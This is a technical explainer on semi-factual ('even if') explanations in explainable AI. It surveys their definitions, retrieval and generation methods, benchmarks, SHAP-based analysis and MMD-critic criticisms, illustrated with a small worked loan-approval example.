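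Other philosophers treat semi-factuals as a kind of counterfactual. Gundersen and colleagues define them as counterfactuals whose second half is true anyway, and pay special attention to those whose first half is irrelevant. For example, you would have read the opening sentence of their paper even if some butterfly in Brazil had drunk a little more nectar. In *'Even if...'*, Bennett says John Pollock was the first philosopher he knows of to attend to these statements, which Pollock treated as one kind of conditional. Bennett and Stephen Barker also argued about what "even" and "still" contribute.

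Aryal and Keane call the semi-factual a special case of the counterfactual, since it too describes something that did not happen. This classification makes little difference to the computation, but the philosophical work helps with the practical questions of what kind of change suits an "even if" sentence and what the listener may conclude from it.

The kind of change depends on the word "even", which *A Compositional Semantics for 'Even If' Conditionals* (Vidal, 2017) analyses using a scale. Aryal and Keane cite a similar analysis of "Even Neville passed the exam", in which Neville is low on a scale of academic ability. The sentence about Q's income likewise places 6 towards the favourable end of a scale, so the applicant will infer that a score of 5 would not have been enough either. That inference is easy when only one feature changes, but much harder when two features move in opposite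 directions.

It is less clear what the listener may conclude. According to Crupi and Iacona (2022), "even if p, q" seems to imply that p does not support q. In a stronger example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "even if" identifies something that is not a cause. Suzy throws a rock at a window while Billy ties his shoes, and the window would have shattered even if Billy had not tied them. But Q's income does matter to the refusal, since the bank would have approved an income score of 7. The semi-factual means only that two more points are too few. An applicant who read it like the sentence about Billy's shoes would wrongly conclude that income makes no difference.

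### Rival definitions

The standard definition of a counterfactual is the smallest change that alters the outcome, although researchers measure "smallest" in different ways. Semi-factuals have no universally accepted formalisation, which Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, attribute to a conflict between two aims. A semi-factual should change the inputs as much as possible without altering the outcome, but it should also change few of them, so that people can follow it. The definitions differ mainly in how they treat this conflict.

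Yampolsky and colleagues ignore the second aim. They define the semi-factual as the stored case that is furthest from the query and has the same label:

$$y(x_{sf})=y(q)\quad\text{and}\quad d(x_{sf},q)\ge d(x,q)\ \text{ for every stored case } x \text{ with } y(x)=y(q)$$

This is the definition of the nearest unlike neighbour with "largest" in place of "smallest" and "same outcome" in place of "different outcome". For Q, the formula returns R3, at a distance of 7.21. Yampolsky and colleagues prefer explanations that change few features, but they use sparsity to score the results, not to define a semi-factual, and they note that there is no firm evidence that fewer changes always make a better explanation. Their illustration does not fit the formula very well, because it describes an applicant who would still be refused after slightly improving their credit score, whereas the formula selects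 the least similar refused applicant in the files.

The formula also depends heavily on the distance measure. Yampolsky and colleagues explain random forests, models made up of many decision trees, and count two cases as close if the trees often sort them into the same final group. Cases that never share a group with the query are all at the maximum distance of 1, so if several of them have the right outcome, they tie for furthest and the definition does not identify a single semi-factual.

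Aryal and Keane, in their 2026 paper on informative semi-factuals, try to satisfy both aims by treating one feature differently from the rest. Their semi-factual has the same prediction as the query, differs from it on a key feature, stays close to it on all the others, and is plausible given the distribution of the data. If *k* is the key feature, they look for a case *x* that makes the first of these quantities large and the second small:

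$$|x_k-q_k|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{i\neq k}|x_i-q_i|$$

If income is the key feature, R2 differs from Q by two points on income and otherwise matches Q. If credit record is the key feature, R3 differs from Q by six points, but its income is also four points away from Q's, which is not close. R1 has the same income as Q, but its credit record differs by only one point. R2 therefore best fits the definition.

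The formula picks R2 partly by luck, because an absolute difference ignores direction. If a program can generate cases, the largest single-feature change that keeps Q's refusal is lowering the income score by four points, to 0. In whole points, the score can be raised only by two, to 6, without changing the refusal. "Even if your income score were 0, we would still refuse you" therefore satisfies the formula but gives the applicant no useful information. According to Artelt and colleagues, some other methods avoid this by looking for sparse changes that don't move the case further from the decision boundary.

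*Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) defines a semi-factual as the maximum change that keeps the prediction the same. This resembles Yampolsky and colleagues' definition, but Alfano and colleagues consider every possible case, not only the stored ones, and measure change by counting the features that differ. Their features are all binary, and Artelt and colleagues remark that the definition is only meaningful for binary or other categorical features.

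In an example from Alfano and colleagues, a company's model considers whether an applicant wants a part-time job, asks for less than $5,000 a month, and would work on site. It rejects only people who want to work part-time and ask for $5,000 or more, so it accepts an applicant who wants a full-time job on site and asks for less than $5,000. Changing all three answers would lead to rejection, but the applicant could change two and still be accepted, either by asking for $5,000 or more and working remotely, or by working part-time and remotely. Both options fit the definition equally well, so Alfano and colleagues let applicants state which features they would rather change. An applicant who cares more about pay than hours would get the first option.

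Both answers include remote work, which the model ignores. A definition that counts changes will always include such features, because changing them doesn't affect the decision. This is fine for an applicant who wants to know how much they could change and still be accepted, which is the use Alfano and colleagues have in mind. But it makes the explanation longer without helping to explain why the model accepted the applicant.

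The fourth definition starts from the features that stay the same. Artelt and colleagues describe it as the smallest set of features that is sufficient for the outcome, whatever values the others take. For the job applicant, wanting full-time work and asking for less than $5,000 are each sufficient on their own. Keeping one of these facts fixed and varying the other two features gives exactly the two semi-factuals that Alfano and colleagues found.

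The two definitions do not always agree. A sufficient set guarantees the outcome whatever values the other features take, whereas the maximum change needs only one combination of values that leaves the outcome the same. In the loan example, R3 shows that both of Q's scores can change without altering the refusal. But neither score is sufficient for refusal on its own, so the smallest sufficient set is the whole application. An applicant with an income of 4 would be approved with a credit record of 6, and one with a credit record of 3 would be approved with an income of 7.

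Kenny and Huang object to treating sufficient features and semi-factuals as the same thing. They argue that finding the sufficient features gives no guidance on how to construct a meaningful semi-factual. More importantly, the sufficient features may be the only ones a person can act on, and since those have to stay fixed, the person is left with nothing they can change. If the bank also recorded age but its model ignored it, income and credit record would be sufficient for Q's refusal, and the only available "even if" statement would be "even if you were twenty years older, we would still refuse you". That is true, but Q cannot act on it. The objection shows that sufficient features do not help to choose a useful "even if" statement, although they support many true ones.

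### One applicant, several answers

Applied to the four refused applicants in the case base, the definitions disagree about what to show Q.

| Definition | Result for Q | "We would still refuse you, even if ..." |
|---|---|---|
| A fortiori case | R2 (6,3) | your income score were 6 |
| Furthest case with the same outcome | R3 (0,9) | your income score were 0 and your credit record 9 |
| Large change to one key feature | R2 (6,3) | your income score were 6 |
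| Most features changed | R3 (0,9) and R4 (2,0), tied | your income score were 2 and your credit record 0 (R4) |
| Smallest sufficient set | Income 4 and credit record 3 | No sentence, since nothing may change |

Only R2 makes a good "even if" sentence. R4 is worse than Q on both scores. Nobody would expect the bank to approve an applicant like that, so "even if" sounds absurd. R1 has the same problem to a lesser degree.

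R3 is more troublesome because its credit record of 9 is excellent, and an applicant might be surprised to hear that it is not enough. It is not enough only because R3 has almost no income. The shorter sentence "even if your credit record were 9, we would still refuse you" would be false, since Q's income of 4 and a credit record of 9 sum to 13. The full sentence is true, but the applicant cannot tell whether the bank would still refuse because credit record counts for little or because the fall in income cancels the improvement.

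R2 has neither problem. It has the same credit record as Q and differs only in its higher income, which ought to help, so the sentence about R2 is also true of Q. A real case base will seldom contain such a close match. If R2's credit record had been 2, the bank would have to rescore Q with an income of 6 before it could safely make the same claim about Q. R2's income also happens to be the highest, in whole points, that the model would refuse with a credit record of 3.

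Usage has also shifted on how much a semi-factual should differ from the original case. In Kenny and Keane's 2020 loan example, the bank would have refused the applicant even for a slightly lower amount. By 2023, Aryal and Keane wrote that larger differences make a semi-factual more convincing, and in their examples the applicant doubles or trebles their income. The later view fits the scale analysis of "even" better, because most people would expect a slight change to make no difference.

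### Six requirements

Aryal and Keane drew up their 2023 list of requirements, or desiderata, after reviewing the philosophy and psychology of "even if". There are six.

1. The semi-factual contradicts some of the query's facts but has the same outcome.
2. It changes few features, ideally a single key feature, and the others are equal. "Equal" can mean within some threshold.
3. The change to the key feature is plausible and is one that could be made in practice, so that the resulting case lies within the range of the real data.
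4. People find it convincing even though it may surprise them, for example because they expected the change to alter the outcome.
5. If people accept it, they revise their view of the key feature's causal role.
6. It does not mislead. The key feature must not be a stand-in for some other variable, the result must hold up under small variations nearby, the change must respect cause and effect in the domain, and other things must be equal, "verifiably so".

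R2 meets the first three requirements. It is a real applicant who differs from Q only in income, and incomes can rise. Whether it meets the fourth and fifth depends on the applicant and can't be calculated from the scores. Aryal and Keane admit that the list is demanding and that it is unclear whether any current method meets it. They add that researchers still have to specify how to select the key feature and how to measure plausibility, convincingness and surprise in user studies.

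The requirements also conflict with one another. A surprising semi-factual needs a large change, but in the loan example a large change in the favourable direction brings the case close to the decision boundary. R2's scores sum to 9, so one more point of credit record would lead to approval. This makes the bank's most impressive "even if" its least robust. The fifth requirement is also in tension with the sixth. People are supposed to revise their view of the key feature, but Q's applicant would be misled if they concluded that income does not count. The correct conclusion is that income counts, but two points cannot make up for a credit record of 3.

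### Other things being equal

That last clause brings in a feature that is not in the semi-factual. Aryal and Keane (2023) wanted to exclude such features. They held that other things must be equal and that the unchanged outcome should not depend on subtle interactions with other variables.

By March 2026, Aryal and Keane had changed their minds and argued that a counterfactual does assume that other things are equal. An applicant who hears "if only you had asked for $68,000 instead of $70,000" takes it that the smaller amount alone would have changed the decision. Semi-factuals "do not seem to assume" this. An applicant who asked for $70,000 and learns that the bank would refuse them even $10,000 will naturally wonder whether the real obstacle is something else, such as their age, income or credit rating. Aryal and Keane call these unmentioned factors hidden features and conclude that an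 explanation should name the one that matters. In Goodman's example, the hidden feature would be the wetness of the match.

In the main example, Mark has a fair credit score of 550 and has successfully applied for a $20,000 loan. He assumes the bank would reject him if he asked for much more, as it rejected his friend Mary, who has a credit score of 300 and wanted $70,000. From a plain semi-factual, he learns that he could ask for $65,000 and still succeed. An informative one also includes the reason, which is his fair credit score.

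The 2026 definition still uses "other things being equal" as a rule for constructing the case. The semi-factual must stay close to the query on every feature except the key one, and Mark's credit score remains at 550 throughout. But Aryal and Keane drop the assumption that the listener will take other things to be equal. They offer this as an observation about how such statements work. It is plausible, but people's liking for explanations that name a hidden feature would not by itself show that a bare semi-factual makes them look for one.

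The view of interactions between features, however, really has reversed. The 2023 list treated them as a possible source of misunderstanding, but a semi-factual must now also show one to count as informative. As the key feature moves from its value in the query to its value in the semi-factual, its contribution to the outcome must weaken, while the contribution of another feature, whose value stays the same, must grow. In Mark's case, the more he asks for, the less the loan amount supports acceptance and the more his credit score does. Aryal and Keane call this a seesaw pattern, and they found it in 89% of the best semi-factuals from their test of eight earlier methods.

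The condition on the key feature also adds the direction that the basic definition lacked. Raising Q's income score to 6 qualifies because it weakens the case for refusal, but lowering it to 0 no longer does, because that strengthens the case. The condition on the hidden feature fits the bank's model less well. The model adds the two scores, so Q's credit record contributes three points whatever the income score is, and its contribution to the total cannot grow. The bank can still give the applicant a simple explanation. With an income score of 6, a credit record of 4 would have been enough, so the bank could say, "Even if your income score were 6, we would still refuse you, because your credit record is only 3."

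## How is a good semi-factual found, and does a counterfactual help?

With only four refused applicants, it is easy to see that R2 is the one to show Q, but a bank with thousands of past customers needs a rule for finding such a case. In *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, Aryal and Keane (2024) estimate that there are more than 150 methods for computing counterfactuals and fewer than ten for semi-factuals. They divide the semi-factual methods into those that first find a counterfactual to use as a guide and those that don't. Using a counterfactual this way makes intuitive sense, because a feature that changes the outcome in a counterfactual may also be a good one to change in a semi-factual.

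### Utilities set by hand

The oldest method uses no counterfactual. Doyle and colleagues retrieved the query's nearest neighbours and then re-ranked them by how convincing each would be as a precedent. Cummins and Bridge write the score of a case *x* with the same outcome as the query as

$$\text{Utility}(q,x)=\frac{\sum_f w_f\,u_f(q_f,x_f,c)}{\sum_f w_f}$$

Here *c* is the query's outcome and *w* is the weight of feature *f*. The function *u* is an expert-drawn curve that gives the value of each possible difference between the case and the query on that feature.

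Suppose the bank's expert awards one point of utility for every point by which a refused applicant beats Q, and deducts one for every point by which they fall short. With equal weights, R2 gets 2 for income and 0 for credit record, while R3 gets −4 and 6. The totals are equal, so the expert has to make the utility curves nonlinear, for instance by awarding no more utility beyond three points. R3's total then drops to −1, and R2 ranks higher. Experts did ask for curves of this kind. In the bronchiolitis system, for example, they wanted the curve for a child's age to fall off sharply as a precedent became more remote from the query.

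The problem is that each feature needs a curve for each outcome, which makes four curves for the bank but 40 for a data set with 20 features and two outcomes. The curves also depend on what a particular group of users finds convincing. According to Aryal and Keane's 2023 survey, Doyle and colleagues had to redefine theirs halfway through one user test. When people mostly preferred KLEOR's cases to those chosen using hand-set utilities, Cummins and Bridge conceded that the curves might be wrong for the domain, and that finding the right ones would take even more work.

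### Searching towards the nearest unlike neighbour

KLEOR, short for "knowledge lite explanation oriented retrieval", needs only the similarity measure that a case-based classifier already has. Cummins and Bridge reasoned that the decision boundary must lie somewhere between the query and its nearest unlike neighbour, *n*. The simplest of their three variants, Sim-Miss, therefore picks the case on the query's side that is most similar to *n*:

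$$x_{sf}=\underset{x\in X,\;y(x)=y(q)}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\operatorname{Sim}(x,n)$$

Sim-Miss can go wrong if the refused applicants form several separate clusters, because the one most similar to *n* may lie on the far side of it from the query. Global-Sim guards against this by considering only cases that are more similar to the query than *n* is:

$$\operatorname{Sim}(q,x)>\operatorname{Sim}(q,n)$$

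Attr-Sim applies the same test to each feature separately. It keeps the cases that pass on the most features, and from these it picks the one most similar to *n*. (Aryal and Keane print these conditions as terms added to the similarity score, but in the original they come first and the comparison with *n* comes last.)

For Q, the nearest unlike neighbour is A1, at (6,5).

| Refused case | Distance to A1 | Closer to Q than A1 is? | Features on which it is closer to Q than A1 is |
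|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (4,2) | 3.61 | Yes | 2 |
| R2 (6,3) | 2.00 | Yes | 1 |
| R3 (0,9) | 7.21 | No | 0 |
| R4 (2,0) | 6.40 | No | 0 |

Sim-Miss and Global-Sim both pick R2. Attr-Sim, the most elaborate variant, picks R1, which is a worse applicant than Q and makes a useless "even if". It does so because R2 has the same income as A1, and a tie fails the test. R1's credit record passes the test even though it lies on the wrong side of Q's, because similarity ignores direction. Cummins and Bridge wrongly say that for numerical features the test amounts to requiring a value strictly between the query's and the unlike neighbour's. That rule would not help here either, because no refused applicant would pass it on either feature, and KLEOR would fall back on the nearest like neighbour, which is R1 again.

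When several neighbours vote on the outcome, an approved applicant may be surrounded and outvoted by refused ones, so a case between the query and that applicant may not be near the boundary. To address this, Cummins and Bridge use the nearest unlike neighbour that is further from the nearest like neighbour than the query is. A1 meets this condition because its distance from R1 is 3.61, while Q's distance from R1 is only 1.

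The test of the KLEOR variants used data from 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs, with 4,200 queries over 100 random splits. Sim-Miss fell back on the nearest like neighbour for 20% of the queries, Attr-Sim for 24% and Global-Sim for 41%. All three chose the same case 43% of the time. KLEOR takes less work than setting utilities by hand, but it rarely gives the same answers, as each variant agreed with the hand-set utilities on only 4% to 6% of queries. KLEOR also risks choosing cases with wrongly recorded values or outcomes, because these tend to sit at the edge of their class, where KLEOR searches. The utility curves can avoid this problem.

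### Modelling the neighbourhood

The local-region method, which comes from the 2009 work by Cunningham and Nugent with Doyle, estimates where the boundary runs near the query. It fits a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, to the stored cases around the query. It then picks the neighbour that has the query's outcome but is least certain to have it:

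$$x_{sf}=\underset{x\in C}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;LR(x)$$

*C* is the set of neighbours with the query's outcome, and *LR* is the local model's probability for that outcome. Nugent and Cunningham's 2005 method also used a local model, but only to weight features when searching for similar cases.

If the local model weighted income and credit record equally, as the bank's model does, R2 and R3 would tie, because both sum to 9. Only the limit on the neighbourhood's size would then exclude R3, and that limit can be loose. In their benchmarks, Aryal and Keane built each local model from at least 200 cases of each class. Their diabetes data set has only 392 cases, so a neighbourhood that large would take in most or all of the data.

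### The most distant neighbour

Counterfactual research has a simple baseline in the nearest unlike neighbour. In 2023, Aryal and Keane proposed an equivalent for semi-factuals, the Most Distant Neighbour (MDN). Its name is slightly misleading, since it looks for a case that is far from the query on one feature and equal to it on as many others as possible. For each feature *f*, the method separates the cases with the query's outcome into those with higher values and those with lower ones. Within each set *S*, it scores every case:

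$$s_f(x)=\frac{m(x)}{F}+\frac{|x_f-q_f|}{\max_{z\in S}|z_f-q_f|}$$

Here *m*(*x*) is the number of the *F* features on which the case equals the query. For continuous features, "equal" means within 20% of a standard deviation. The second term is the difference on feature *f* divided by the largest such difference in the set. The case with the highest score on any feature becomes the semi-factual.

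| Feature | Direction | Best refused case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Higher | R2 | 1/2 + 2/2 = 1.5 |
| Income | Lower | R3 | 0/2 + 4/4 = 1 |
| Credit record | Higher | R3 | 0/2 + 6/6 = 1 |
| Credit record | Lower | R4 | 0/2 + 3/3 = 1 |

MDN therefore selects R2, as Sim-Miss does, without using any approved applicant. But it treats higher and lower values alike. If the bank had also refused somebody with scores of (0,3), that person's MDN total would be 1/2 + 4/4 = 1.5, which ties with R2. The explanation might then tell the original applicant that the bank would refuse them even if they had no income. KLEOR would not select (0,3), because it is far from A1.

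### Stopping just before the boundary

The methods so far retrieve stored cases. PIECE, which Kenny and Keane introduced in their 2020 paper, generates a new one on the way to a counterfactual. It looks for features of the query that would be unusual in the other class, changes them to typical values for that class, and stops just before the prediction changes. Aryal and Keane's 2026 paper describes a version for tables of data:

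1. Split the training cases by the model's prediction, and fit a probability distribution to each feature within each group.
2. Calculate how unusual each of the query's values would be in the other group. For a continuous feature, this is the smaller of the two tails, $\min\{F(q_f),\,1-F(q_f)\}$, where *F* gives the share of that group's distribution lying below a value.
3. Starting with the most unusual feature, replace the query's value with the other group's expected value.
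4. Continue until the next change would alter the prediction. The last version before that is the semi-factual.

Three approved applicants are too few to fit a distribution, but enough to show the order in which PIECE changes features. Q's credit record of 3 is lower than that of any approved applicant, whereas A2 has the same income as Q, so PIECE starts with credit record. Raising Q's credit record to 6.67, the average among approved applicants, would bring the sum to 10.67, which the model approves, so PIECE stops before making any change and returns Q itself. If it had started with income, it would have produced (6.33,3), close to R2. Changing a whole feature at a time is too coarse for a model with two features, though this matters less when there are 20.

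The original version works on images, where the features are the activations of neurons in a network. Many neurons are silent for a given image, so PIECE models each one in two parts:

$$p(x_i)=(1-\theta_i)\,\delta(x_i)+\theta_i f_i(x_i)$$

θ is the probability that neuron *i* fires for images of the other class, and *f* is the distribution of its activation when it does. The function δ is 1 if the neuron is silent and 0 otherwise. An activation is exceptional if its probability falls below a threshold. After PIECE has adjusted the exceptional activations, a second network generates an image whose activations match the adjusted ones as closely as possible.

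### The 2023 benchmark

Aryal and Keane first compared MDN with four older methods (the three KLEOR variants and local-region), using each of the more than 107,000 cases in seven data sets as a query. MDN came first on three of six measures, with local-region close behind.

MDN's three wins are weak evidence in its favour, because two of the measures are of distance from the query, which MDN searches for, and the third is MDN's own scoring function. KLEOR likewise did best on the quality it searches for, closeness to the nearest unlike neighbour. MDN did badly on sparsity. In three of the data sets, all of its semi-factuals fell into the band with the most feature differences. It also ranked fourth for closeness to the query's class, probably because a search for distant cases turns up outliers.

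To fix this, Aryal and Keane, in *Testing Most Distant Neighbor (MDN) Variants for Semi-Factual Explanations in XAI*, divided the original score by the number of features that differ. For R2 this number is 1, so its score stays at 1.5, while R3's falls from 1 to 0.5. Another variant divides the relative change on the key feature by the distance on all the others. In the data set on adult incomes, this raised the share of semi-factuals with a single changed feature from 3% to 28%, but their average distance from the query fell by about 40%. The formula also fails in the ideal case, where only the key feature differs from the query. R1 and R2 each differ from Q on one feature, so the distance on the remaining feature is zero and both scores are infinite, however small the change.

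Across 13 methods and variants, the first repair ranked highest overall, followed closely by the original MDN and then Attr-Sim. However, outside the adult income and blood alcohol data, no method found single-feature semi-factuals for more than 2.3% of queries. Keane and Smyth found that stored cases from another class rarely differ from a query on only one feature, and such cases are just as rare within the query's own class.

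### Does guidance decide the ranking?

In their 2024 comparison, Aryal and Keane tested four methods guided by counterfactuals and four unguided ones. The guided methods were KLEOR; PIECE; C2C-VAE, a neural network that blends the query with a generated case of the other class; and DiCE, Mothilal and colleagues' search for diverse counterfactuals, adapted to keep the outcome the same. The unguided methods were MDN, with the sparser score; local-region; DSER, which explains why a model declines to make a prediction; and S-GEN, which looks for changes that would benefit the user.

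The seven data sets were the same as before, but the five metrics were partly new:

- distance from the query, where further is better;
- plausibility, measured by distance to the nearest training case;
- confusability, or how close the semi-factual comes to the other class compared with its own;
- robustness, or how little the semi-factual moves when the query changes slightly;
- sparsity.

Methods guided by a counterfactual did not consistently rank above or below unguided ones. MDN, which is unguided, had the best average rank, followed by C2C-VAE, which is guided, and local-region, which is unguided. Guided and unguided methods continued to alternate further down the ranking. No method led on most of the metrics, and the top three each had obvious weaknesses.

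| Rank on each metric (of 8) | MDN | C2C-VAE | Local-region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Plausibility | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Confusability | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Robustness | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Sparsity | 4 | 8 | 7 |

MDN's first place should be treated with some caution. Aryal and Keane had revised its score after seeing its results on these same data sets, while KLEOR was tested only as Attr-Sim, the variant that picks R1 for Q. The average also depends on which metrics it includes, and the metrics conflict. The 2023 benchmark gave better scores to semi-factuals close to the nearest unlike neighbour, whereas the confusability metric gives worse scores to those too near the other class. DSER had the best sparsity score in six of the seven data sets and the worst distance score in all seven, because its semi-factuals barely differ from the query.

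The distinction between guided and unguided methods is also somewhat blurred. Local-region counts as unguided because it singles out no particular counterfactual, but it needs cases from the other class to locate the boundary. DiCE counts as guided, but Aryal and Keane reported in 2026 that they had set it to search for cases in the query's own class, so its search involved no counterfactual. The comparison shows that a method can do well without a counterfactual. It is weaker evidence that a counterfactual makes no difference, because no two of the eight methods differ only in whether they use one.

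Whether a method retrieves or generates cases predicts its strengths better than whether it uses a counterfactual. The retrieval methods (MDN, KLEOR and local-region) gave more plausible semi-factuals, as expected, because they return real cases. MDN and KLEOR were also the least confusable in most data sets. Generated semi-factuals were usually further from the query, with the top distance score in five of the seven data sets. DSER, PIECE and DiCE, which all generate cases, were the sparsest methods in every data set.

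Aryal and Keane also credit the guided methods with better robustness, naming C2C-VAE, PIECE and DiCE, which all generate their cases. KLEOR, a guided method that retrieves its cases, was the least robust in six of the data sets, while the unguided DSER was among the most robust throughout. Generation therefore seems to explain robustness better than guidance does, although S-GEN, which also generates its cases, was erratic. A generator can adjust its answer slightly when the query changes, but a retrieval method has to keep the same case or switch to another.

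### Looking for the hidden feature

The Informative Semi-Factuals method, which Aryal and Keane published in March 2026, generates cases without being guided by a counterfactual. It also looks for the hidden feature that keeps the outcome the same, as Mark's credit score does when he asks for a larger loan. To find this feature, the method follows a path from the query to the semi-factual and checks for the seesaw pattern.

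If φ is a feature's contribution to the prediction and *t* runs from 0 at the query to 1 at the semi-factual, the trend of feature *j* is

$$T_j=\int_0^1\frac{d}{dt}\phi_j(t)\,dt$$

This integral is just the contribution at the end of the path minus the contribution at the start. The key feature's trend must be clearly negative, and the hidden feature is the one whose trend is highest among the rest. In practice the method works as follows:

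1. Choose a feature as the key feature. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters a population of candidate cases, looks for large changes to that feature and small changes to the others. The candidates must keep the query's outcome and be plausible.
2. Draw a straight line from the query to each candidate and create ten intermediate cases along it.
3. Calculate every feature's contribution at each step.
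4. Measure each trend with Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of steps and subtracts the share in which the contribution falls from the share in which it rises. A steady fall gives −1 and a steady rise gives 1.
5. Keep the candidate whose key feature has the lowest tau, which must be below −0.3. The feature with the highest tau is the hidden feature.
6. Repeat with every other feature as the key feature, and choose the best result.

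A case counts as plausible here if the logarithm of its estimated probability density lies within 1.5 standard deviations of the average. The constraint as printed would admit only cases outside that range, presumably by mistake.

Aryal and Keane based the method on their finding that 89% of the best earlier semi-factuals showed the seesaw. They checked a sample of 10,300, counting a semi-factual as best if it had the highest combined score among the eight methods for its query. The share ranged from 86% to 92% across the data sets. They concluded that good semi-factuals had always had this property.

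They then ran the new method on 38,223 queries from five data sets and compared each result with the best semi-factual from the eight earlier methods for that query, which is a demanding standard. The new method produced the seesaw pattern more often in all five data sets, and almost 100% of the time in four. This confirms that the program works, but the result was almost guaranteed because the method selects cases for this pattern. The comparison of quality is more informative. The new semi-factuals were sparser and more clearly within the query's class in all five data sets, and they were further from the query and more plausible in most. Robustness, one of the five metrics used in 2024, was not reported.

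The drawback is the amount of computation needed. The genetic algorithm runs for 100 generations with a population of 50, so it examines about 5,000 candidates for each key feature, or about 100,000 for a query with 20 features. Aryal and Keane acknowledge the problem and suggest selecting the most relevant features first.

### Does the seesaw depend on how contributions are measured?

The method calculates each feature's contribution with SHAP, a widely used technique for dividing a prediction among the input features. SHAP adds the features one at a time, averaging over the data for those not yet added, and measures how much each one changes the prediction. A feature's SHAP value is its average effect over all possible orders.

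In the bank example, the model refuses four of the seven stored applicants, so the starting value is 4/7. If Q's credit record of 3 is added first, the model refuses six of the seven combinations of that record with a stored income, which raises the value to 6/7. Adding Q's income makes refusal certain and raises the value to 1. In the opposite order, Q's income leaves the value at 4/7 and the credit record then raises it to 1. Credit record contributes 2/7 in one order and 3/7 in the other, an average of 5/14. Income contributes 1/7 and 0, an average of 1/14. The same calculation for R2 gives 6/14 for credit record and 0 for income.

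Aryal and Keane use "main effects" instead of these ordinary SHAP values. Main effects leave out what two features do only in combination. With just two features, a feature's main effect is what it contributes when it is added first.

| Contribution, from Q to R2 | Income | Credit record |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the bank's total | 4 → 6 | 3 → 3 |
| SHAP value for refusal | 1/14 → 0 | 5/14 → 6/14 |
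| SHAP main effect for refusal | 0 → −1/7 | 2/7 → 2/7 |

Only the ordinary SHAP values show a trade-off between features. They must, because they always add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting value. If the prediction does not change, the other features must together gain whatever one feature loses. This trade-off is less strict when the output is a probability, as it is for the random forest in Aryal and Keane's tests, because a probability can move towards the boundary without changing the predicted class.

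Main effects avoid this bookkeeping, but they leave out two-feature combinations, such as Mark's credit score mattering more when he asks for a larger loan. If his credit score stays at 550, its main effect can change only through combinations of three or more features, traces of which remain in SHAP's main effects. The pattern could also appear because the search keeps the supposedly unchanged features close to the query's values, but not necessarily equal to them. Either way, the measure doesn't quite capture the effect described in Mark's story. Kendall's tau also makes small effects hard to tell from large ones, because a contribution that rises by a tiny amount at every step gets the maximum score of 1.

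The 89% figure also lacks a comparison. With 20 features, any of the other 19 contributions could rise while the key feature's falls, so poor semi-factuals might show the pattern nearly as often. Aryal and Keane report no figure for poor or randomly chosen semi-factuals, or for any attribution method other than SHAP. The claim that their method has found the reason for the outcome relies on SHAP, but the evidence that it finds sparse, distant and plausible cases does not, since those metrics are calculated without SHAP.

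This matters because the explanation presents the attribution as the reason for the decision. In one scenario from their user study, a 57-year-old woman asked for a loan of $14,318 and the bank refused. The explanation she gets is that the bank would have refused her even $1,397 because of her age. A counterfactual can check this claim. The bank can keep the loan at $1,397, change her age, and run the model again. If no other age leads to approval, her age is at best an incomplete reason. The same check succeeds for Q, because with an income score of 6, raising the credit record from 3 to 4 changes the decision.

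## What makes a case a criticism?

Unlike a counterfactual or a semi-factual, a criticism depends on a set of prototypes rather than a query, so it is the same for Q, R4 and every other applicant. Here the criticism is R3, which resembles neither of the bank's two prototypes, R1 and A1. R3 shows that these prototypes don't represent every applicant, but it doesn't explain any particular decision.

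The idea of a criticism comes from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), who argued in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that prototypes alone rarely capture a complicated data set. In their slides, they imagine someone who has just received a billion images and wants to know what they are like. Their method, MMD-critic, picks a few typical images as prototypes, then picks as criticisms a few images that the prototypes fail to cover.

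The word "criticism" comes from statistics, where criticising a model means looking for places where it disagrees with the data. *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017) describes how Lloyd and Ghahramani did this in 2015 by generating artificial data from a model and comparing them with the real observations. MMD-critic uses the same mathematics but replaces the artificial data with the prototypes. The "model" being criticised is therefore the set of prototypes, not the software that approves loans.

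### Matching the prototypes to the data

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of points differ. It needs a kernel, which is a similarity function *k* that meets certain mathematical conditions. With *n* stored cases *x* and *m* prototypes *z*, the formula, as Jitkrittum (2017), in slides of the same title, sets it out, is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z_j)$$

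The first term is the average similarity among the stored cases, which is fixed. The second is twice the average similarity between the stored cases and the prototypes, so prototypes that resemble many cases lower the discrepancy. The third is the average similarity among the prototypes, so near-duplicate prototypes raise the discrepancy. A good set of prototypes therefore has to be representative and varied.

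Other fields use the measure for the same reason. *ICLHerd* (2026), which selects training data for language models, points out that the formula itself penalises a lack of diversity, whereas earlier work needed a separate rule. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) compares sets of text with it. Both the MMD-critic experiments and *DataPrep-Bench* use a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off with the squared distance:

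$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\right)$$

With this kernel, *DataPrep-Bench* notes, the discrepancy between two distributions is zero only if they are identical.

For the bank, the simpler similarity 1/(1 + distance) is enough. Identical applicants have a similarity of 1, and applicants four points apart have a similarity of 0.2. With R1 and A1 as prototypes, the squared discrepancy is 0.29 − 0.63 + 0.61 = 0.27.

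Testing every possible set of prototypes takes too long for a large case base, so MMD-critic uses a greedy method that starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the case that lowers the discrepancy most. In the bank example, it first adds A1, which gives a discrepancy of 0.65, and then R1, which lowers it to 0.27. The *k*-medoids method happened to choose the same two applicants.

A greedy search can miss the best set. Among the bank's 21 possible pairs, R2 and A2 are slightly better than R1 and A1, at 0.263 against 0.266. There is a guarantee that the search achieves at least 63% of the best possible value, where the value is the reduction in discrepancy that the prototypes achieve, but it holds only under strict conditions. In the version that Jitkrittum gives, no two different cases may have a similarity above

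$$\frac{k_*}{n^3+2n^2-2n-3}$$

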